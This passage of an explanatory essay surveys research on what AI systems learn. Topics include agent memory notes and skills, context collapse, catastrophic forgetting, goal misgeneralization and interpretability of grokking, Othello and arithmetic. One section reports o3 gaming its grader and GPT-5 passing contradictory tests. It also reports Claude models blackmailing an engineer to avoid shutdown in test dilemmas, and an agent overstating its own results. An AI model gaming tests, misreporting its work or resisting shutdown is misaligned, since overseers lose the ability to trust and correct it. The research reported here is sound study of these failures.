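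Some other published gains are weaker evidence of learning. In *Evolver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a company's system on the same tasks that had supplied its lessons, and the system gave priority to lessons from the task it was attempting. Its success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.5%. In 265 pairs of runs where the agent succeeded both with and without lessons, the lessons cut the amount of text the model processed by about 18%. This is closer to what Dietterich calls symbol-level learning, since the agent reached the same result with less work.

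Agents can save tools as well as advice. In *Mem²Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes new tools when it needs them and uses past lessons to write them better. It averaged 70.2% over eight benchmarks, against 58.4% for the best system that learned from experience with a fixed set of tools. About 60% of that gap comes from one benchmark, GAIA, where many tasks require searching the web or reading files, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of tools than for the value of lessons. The agent's advantage over the best system that made tools without using lessons was 6.5 points.

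### When a model rewrites all its notes

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues found that a model can destroy its notes by rewriting the whole set after each task to keep it tidy. In one experiment, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no notes.

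They call this context collapse. The loss was sudden in that case, but gradual loss would also cause trouble. If each rewrite preserved 99% of the details, only about 37% would remain after 100 rewrites, and the model can't restore a detail that is missing from the text it is rewriting.

ACE avoids rewriting its whole playbook by giving each entry an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model proposes a few additions or changes, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook, leaving the other entries unchanged. Hippocam repeatedly condenses its older history, but it keeps the original messages from which each summary was made so that the agent can look up details.

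That difference shows up when an agent has to remember events instead of lessons. On a test of recall over long, interleaved conversations, Zeng and colleagues report 88.7% for Hippocam and 0% for ACE, whose playbook of general advice contains little about what people said in particular conversations.

### Thirty hours on an island

Agents can collect experience before anyone gives them a goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious but set no task. Every hour the researchers cleared each agent's conversation and reset its island, so only the agent's files carried over.

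The agents built towers, drew patterns on the ground, invented sports and ran experiments, recording what they found. After 30 hours, the researchers gave them four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents that used the same model but had empty notes.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
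| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two built only four blocks high | Similar scores, all more than four blocks high |

Because the model was the same, the difference had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by erasing single pieces of knowledge. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When they removed every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals didn't change.

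The experienced agents may have learned something useful even though the groups scored similarly, since an hour may be long enough for a newcomer to learn the same skills. But experience seemed to hurt on the tallest tower, where two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had recorded that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and when the researchers erased the record, the agent built significantly taller towers.

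A true note could also do harm. Agent 1 had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the designers of the simulation hadn't known. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire within the hour, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable than throwing. The researchers edited the notes of only three selected agents, so these experiments show that a single note can matter a great deal, but not how often that happens.

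Notes about what is impossible are especially hard to correct, because an agent that follows them never sees the evidence against them. One agent recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, then discovered the mistake when it tried again at a greater height. Agents rarely deleted anything, and their files grew at a roughly steady rate throughout the 30 hours.

### How lessons go wrong

In ordinary work, there is often no benchmark to show whether a task succeeded. When Allard and colleagues had their agent judge its own runs, it was right only 70% of the time, and its success rate on new tasks dropped from 56.1% to 51.2%, which removed nearly two thirds of the benefit. If half the runs succeed and the agent misjudges successes and failures equally often, 30% of the lessons about what works come from runs that failed.

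Self-assessment can be much worse than that when an agent doesn't know how much there is to find. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to collect every item in an archive. The agent reported finding 100% of the items but had found only 15.9%. An agent that learned from this run would store the search method as a success.

Even an accurate verdict on whether a run succeeded doesn't explain why it did or didn't. Allard and colleagues found that, on information-finding tasks, lessons from successes lowered their agent's score from 53.6% to 47.6%, while lessons from failures raised it to 67.9%. They suggest that failures help by ruling out bad strategies. A successful run contains many steps that made no difference, and a lesson drawn from it may recommend any of them.

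Retrieval can fail too. Adding lessons at random improved performance up to around 40 to 60 lessons, then reduced it. Choosing 20 lessons by relevance worked better than any random selection, but relevance is hard to judge from a task's description. In the part of the customer-service benchmark where lessons lowered performance, each task combined several smaller problems, so a stored lesson was less likely to fit the combination.

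In Allard and colleagues' main experiment, the agent finished collecting lessons before it used any of them. A deployed agent would use its lessons while still collecting them. When the researchers tried this, the agent did better on the tasks it was collecting lessons from, but the lessons were less useful afterwards. It scored 50.7% on new tasks instead of 56.1%, and the lower figure may be more realistic for a deployed agent. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent with guidance makes fewer basic mistakes, so it records fewer warnings about them.

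### Are people's notes better than an agent's?

Developers often give agents "skills", folders of instructions that sometimes include scripts and reference files. An agent normally sees only a skill's name and short description until it opens the skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, such as detecting intrusions in a network and analysing financial filings. Skills chosen by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

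Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Their pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points in the three combinations tested. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing skills, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller loss on an earlier version of the benchmark, 1.3 points on average.

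This result is weaker evidence against learning from experience than it first appears. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote these skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. They had not yet attempted the task, so they had no outcomes to learn from. The experiment resembles asking an expert to write down rules before looking at any cases, which was the hard part of building expert systems.

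*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing feedback. The agent tries a skill, reads the records of what went wrong, writes as many as four new versions and tests them. A separate reviewer rejects versions that make no real change or that the agent never opens. The results below are for GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills the agent received | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
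| Written by the agent without feedback | 42.9% |
| Chosen by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by the agent using test results | 60.7% |

Part of the improvement came from letting the agent revise its own instructions for revising skills. Without that, the pass rate was 55.9%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because SkillsBench required their skills to contain general expertise and be written independently of the tasks, whereas Tao and colleagues' system wrote a separate skill for each task and revised it against an automatic test. Even so, the skills people wrote were clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The agent's biggest lead was in mathematics, which had only five tasks. The method also needs a reliable automatic test, and producing each skill took about 8.7 million input tokens.

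Skills written by people also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically by prescribing one elaborate procedure without explaining when to use something simpler. Compact and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive documentation raised them by 0.7 points.

In practice, an agent also has to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when agents must choose which skills to load, and when the useful skills are mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000.

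### Why not change the weights instead?

Notes take up space in the model's input whenever it reads them, and the agent has to find the right ones. They also help only with tasks the model can do from written instructions. Training the model on its experience would avoid these limits.

SEAL, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), lets a model write its own training material. After reading a passage, the model might list facts that follow from it, and a training program then uses that list to update the model's weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that help the model answer questions without the passage. With one passage at a time, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

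This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about in neural networks since the 1980s. A very small model shows how it happens. Suppose the output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and the model has learned to answer 1 for the input $(1, 1)$ with both weights at 0.5. It now has to learn to answer 0 for the input $(1, 0)$, where it currently answers 0.5. The smallest change that works is to set $w_1$ to 0. But the answer for $(1, 1)$ is then 0.5 instead of 1, so the model has lost half of what it had learned.

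The model could give both answers exactly with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. Training on the new case alone doesn't find that solution, because nothing in the new case indicates that $w_2$ should rise. Mixing in old cases would solve the problem here, but a developer may no longer have them, and retraining on everything takes more computation as cases accumulate.

Another remedy is to change fewer weights. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how much its score dropped on an older question-answering test. The drop was 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. It was only 11% when they updated just the few entries in a special memory layer that were most specific to the new facts. Forgetting therefore depends heavily on the method, though this experiment tested factual knowledge, not an agent's skills.

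New information in the weights may also fail to override what the model learned before. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Doc-to-LoRA, which converts a document into a small set of added weights. When documents contradicted the original model, accuracy on the new facts fell from 68% to 16% as the model's prior belief got stronger.

An agent can add a note without changing the others, and an agent running on a different model can read them all. Xie gave Claude Sonnet the notes that a stronger model, Claude Opus, had made while compiling a list of Nvidia graphics cards. Sonnet's average coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6%, at about half the cost. This is the kind of copying Simon had in mind. The coverage measure has a weakness, though, because the agents estimated the total number of cards themselves and the notes influenced their estimates. Three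 runs with notes arrived at exactly 266, but their agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right.

As of October 2026, Cloos and colleagues still describe learning continually from a changing stream of experience as a major open challenge. A large and growing body of research works around it by storing what agents learn in text and code. This protects the model's existing abilities, but an agent can still forget what it learned if its notes collapse or it can't find the right one.

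### What should a lesson record?

Gao and colleagues argue that an agent's notes usually leave out the information needed to use them safely. They propose recording each piece of knowledge as

$$\kappa = (c, f, C, \pi, \rho),$$

which stands for its content, its form, the conditions under which it holds, its source and its status. The lesson about email addresses could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
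|---|---|
| Content ($c$) | Look up people's addresses before calling the email tool |
| Form ($f$) | Written guideline |
| Conditions ($C$) | The agent has only names, and the tool accepts only addresses |
| Source ($\pi$) | One failed run by an agent using GPT-5-mini |
| Status ($\rho$) | The tool's error is an observation; its role in the failure is a guess |

Attaching conditions to lessons helps keep them from being too general. For example, if a user declines work reminders in the evening, an agent shouldn't conclude that the user dislikes talking about work. Conditions also help with lessons that go out of date. An agent's notes tend to mix facts about its surroundings, such as how a website is organised, with advice that suited one model, such as which prompt worked. A newer model can reuse the facts, but it should test the advice again.

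A lesson's source and status matter most when a system combines it with others. Gao and colleagues want the system to count ten copies of one report as one piece of evidence, and to keep known exceptions when it turns several cases into a general rule. If a source turns out to be wrong, the system should flag or revise everything that depends on it. EITHER could recheck a repaired rule against all its examples, but an agent can't recheck a lesson this way if it has discarded the run the lesson came from.

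They call combining, checking and revising knowledge "internalization", and consider it the bottleneck. Agents are already good at producing and reading notes, but most systems only add to a store and search it. They hypothesize that as stores become larger, more varied and faster-changing, improving internalization will bring more benefit, relative to the resources it uses, than adding more raw knowledge or giving the model a longer input.

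This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The other evidence partly supports it. Allard and colleagues' agent did nearly ten points better with lessons than with the raw records of earlier runs, so drawing lessons from the records helps. But each lesson came from a single run, and the experiment didn't test whether merging lessons would help further. Merging can also destroy knowledge, as context collapse shows.

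Gao and colleagues propose a direct test that compares two agents with the same model and budget. One would use a carefully maintained store, and the other would have the raw records, a search tool and the ability to run code. They concede that the second agent may be just as accurate on a single question, but they expect the store to help over many tasks, when facts change, or when a different model replaces the original.

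## What has a system learned when its performance improves?

Cloos and colleagues deleted one discovery from an agent's notes, and the agent then built fewer towers, which showed what it had learned. Samuel's checkers program kept no notes, and although anyone could read its weights, people still disagreed about what it had learned.

Scott read the weighted sum in Samuel's program as a model of how the opponent plays. He noticed that the writers who dismissed adjusting a sum as too simple a view of learning still found the program interesting, and he thought their interest came from what the sum represents. He doubted that many people would see that the sum models the opponent on a single reading of Samuel's paper, although the program's trouble after playing weak opponents was a strong hint.

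The hint isn't decisive. A program that was simply learning how good positions are could also get worse after playing weak players, because they lead the game into positions that strong players avoid, which gives the program an unrepresentative sample. A better test would use weights learned against one player to predict the moves of that player and of another equally strong one. If Scott is right, the predictions should be better for the player the program trained against.

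### Different rules with the same score

A score depends only on a system's answers, so two rules that give the same answers to the test cases get the same score. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Suppose two rules disagree on one case in 1,000. A test of 1,000 random cases has a chance of

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

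of containing no disagreement. A longer test would soon find one. But if the rules agree on every case in the population, no test drawn from that population can separate them. Generalization bounds don't help, because they only cover new cases from the same population.

In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin created this problem on purpose. They trained an image classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed 27 students ten of its classifications, including two mistakes: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier. To find which parts of each picture mattered, the researchers used a program that hid parts and measured how the classification changed. After seeing the parts that mattered, only three students still trusted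 the classifier.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% from the other, so a program could do quite well just by identifying the hospital. The researchers found that a network could do this almost perfectly. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, their pneumonia network ranked the patient with pneumonia higher about 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 82% of the time at a third hospital. The drop doesn't prove that the network used the hospital as a clue, since patients and equipment also differ between hospitals.

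### The agent that went right instead of to the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

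Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. Falling into pits would have been a failure of skill. The agent's behaviour could mean that it learned to "go right" or to "go to the tall wall at the end", but further experiments favoured "go right".

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the red line was in the way. The reward during training did not distinguish colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the agent's inductive bias.

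More varied training can separate the rules. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was always near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the goal's position over quite a large area.

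### Models that game their tests

The CoinRun agent had no way to find out that the coin was the goal, but language models sometimes get a high score by a method that they can identify as unwanted. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading software had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked the model ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time.

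METR found such cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks and about 30% on another. The model could see its scoring code in the second collection, which may explain much of the difference. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. When o3 cheated, it raised its score without doing the work, much as EURISKO's rule H59 gained a high worth by adding itself to the records.

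*ImpossibleBench*, published the same year by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, makes cheating easier to count. They altered the automatic tests for coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any model that passes has not followed them. GPT-5 passed the tests for 76% of the problems in one set. Both studies used models from 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 cheat.

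### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also mislead themselves by training a model on cases that resemble their test. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and training on a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

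But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the warning sign without removing most of the problem.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement on it with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also had the best overall audit score. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

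The audits also cover a finite set of cases, and the researchers say they can't rule out bad behaviour that their tests miss. They also found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A model can apparently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers can also investigate which rule a network uses by reading its internal signals, or by changing them and seeing what happens to the answer.

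Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. They trained a small network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call grokking.

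The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. For a pair $a$ and $b$, it does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle, $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It multiplies these sines and cosines together and, by the standard addition formulas of trigonometry, gets the sine and cosine of the combined angle, $w_k(a+b)$.
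3. For every possible answer $c$, it calculates $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which has its highest value, 1, when $c$ is right.
4. It adds up the results for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the $c$ with the highest total.

One circle would not be enough in practice. With $k=1$, an answer that is too high by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about −2.

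The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. If the network had stayed accurate without the five, it would have been using some other method. This evidence is unusually strong because the explanation covers almost everything the network does.

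Nanda and colleagues also measured the circular method during training and found that it developed gradually while the network was still doing badly on unseen pairs. The sudden improvement came later, after a penalty on large weights had removed the memorized answers. Much like Tolman's rats, the network had learned a general method before it showed in the test score.

#### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same problem differently. Zhong and colleagues (2023) distinguished two methods, which they called the clock and the pizza. The clock is the method above, which adds angles. In the pizza method, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors:

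$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction of the result depends on the sum of the two numbers, but its length depends on their difference. A pizza network therefore responds more strongly to some pairs than to others with the same sum.

A formula for one method can fit a network well even when the network uses another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formulas explain 81% of the variation in artificial data made by the pizza method, and vice versa. A more informative check is to hold the difference between the two numbers fixed and measure how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains. Zhong and colleagues found 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in the 2026 paper all scored between 0.976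 and 0.990, so they were using the clock method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training settings can affect which method a network learns. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in a very different kind of system, a network that generates images of the answers.

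### A board inside a network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, each recorded as a list of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

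To look for a representation of the board inside the network, researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's signals whether each square is empty, black or white. A powerful probe might work out most of the board itself, so they also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The probes misclassified about 25% of the squares using the untrained network, but only 1.7% using the best layer of the trained one.

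A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the signals until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which indicates that the network was using the information the probe had found.

A probe's failure can also be misleading, because the probe may be testing for the wrong categories. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20% of the squares wrong when trained to tell black from white, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work when trained to tell "mine" from "yours" instead. These categories suit the network better because it predicts moves for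 both players in turn. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such a probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. That makes it doubtful that networks find the board by replaying the game move by move, because one layer can perform few steps in sequence.

#### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how several kinds of network trained on Othello learn a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on a few labelled games. A network that generalizes by using the board should give the same label to different games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that lead to different boards.

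After training on Othello, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test the training had not helped. With four other types of network, Othello training raised the first score and lowered the second.

When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The earlier error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square on a board of 64, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it get every square right.

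### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

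They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the right law every time, so the search itself was not at fault.

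The experiment shows that this network did not use Newton's law when it had to learn about forces, but it doesn't show why, or what the network used to predict orbits so well. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, the best linear mapping from its internal signals to real positions accounted for only 86% of the variation. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can't reliably calculate distances or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

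Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input, and used probes to look for forces and for the shape of the ellipse.

| | Network sees 2 past positions | Network sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in force that a probe recovers | 99.9% | About 90% |
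| Variation in the shape of the ellipse that a probe recovers | About 90% | 99.8% |
| Prediction of later positions | Worse | Better |

With two positions the network seems to calculate a force, as Newton would, and with 100 it seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler would. Kepler's method gave better predictions because it is less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing a network by its score would have kept the one that seems to fit an ellipse over the one that seems to calculate a force.

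A network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses has learned a real model of planetary motion, not just unrelated tricks, even if it hasn't found Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training. They only read the networks' signals, but to show that a network uses the force, they would need to change the signal that represents it and check that the predicted orbit bends accordingly, as Li's team did with the Othello board.

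### How language models add

Small networks trained on a single task may not be a good guide to language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced each model's internal signals one at a time with signals from a different problem to see which ones affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, their main model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the performance.

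Most of these neurons followed a simple pattern. For example, one was active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Another might respond when the first number is even. The weak effects of many neurons can together make 158 the most likely answer, although no single neuron produces it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

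If the account is right, disabling one type of heuristic should mainly harm the problems it applies to. When a type was disabled, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Disabling the neurons that matched a particular problem did far more damage than disabling the same number of other neurons. However, the researchers chose the types themselves by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so a model using a more systematic method could still appear to use a collection of separate rules.

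Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something more systematic in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked, for example, which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months as points on a circle, it does not rotate around the circle to find the answer, as the small network that adds modulo 113 does.

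Copying signals between problems showed this. Signals from "6 + 8" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and signals from the question about August made it complete an ordinary sum with 14. If the model had been rotating around a circle of months, the signals from the August question should have produced a 2 or the name of a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Different groups of these neurons track the sum with different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10.

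These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron with period 2 separates even sums from odd ones, and one with period 10 responds to the last digit. Either could be called a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues have good reason to call the whole system a general mechanism, because its parts work together and the model reuses them in four tasks. But they studied only addition in one model. Nikankin's team covered all four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, which is hard to explain with one method for all arithmetic.

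### General rules, partial models or heuristics?

Some of this dispute comes from comparing different tasks. Modular addition has a compact exact method, but Nanda's network didn't learn it without the penalty on large weights. Predicting legal moves in Othello requires knowing only part of the board, and Nikankin and colleagues cite evidence that Othello-GPT computes its predictions with many separate heuristics. A network can therefore use heuristics to build a partial model of the board.

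Chess is harder to play well with heuristics alone, because whether a move is good often depends on the replies to it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents the best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its choice of move in certain positions. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in those positions, but the network may rely on heuristics in others.

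Whether a model seems to have an ability also depends on the test, as in the pass@k dispute. Probing tests whether a network contains some information, changing the network's signals tests whether it uses that information, and fine-tuning it on a new task tests whether it builds on the information when it learns. The Othello networks did well on the first two kinds of test and poorly on the third.

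In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, and that it is a mistake to look for the model's understanding in one place. Some of these mechanisms are sound and others crude, and they can support, replace or outweigh one another. People who can explain something well can usually also make predictions about it, but it is unsafe to assume the same of a model, because different mechanisms may produce its explanations and its predictions.

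Llama's mistakes with months fit this description. When it got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the signals into an ordinary sum produced the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model could often add correctly but then failed to convert the sum to a month. Marking only the final answer would make this look like a failure to add.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something to the extent that sound mechanisms are reliably activated and control its answer. They think this matters most to people who have to decide whether to trust a model. In their example, a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't settle whether to trust the diagnosis, because the model may have used shortcuts. The doctor also can't simply look up its record on similar patients, because which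 patients count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify.

Their standard is hard to apply to the largest models. Researchers have traced a network's complete method only in very small networks, and even there they need some idea of what to look for. Liu and colleagues could search for forces and ellipses because physicists already knew about both. A probe for known quantities would miss an undiscovered law, even if a network were using it to make excellent predictions.
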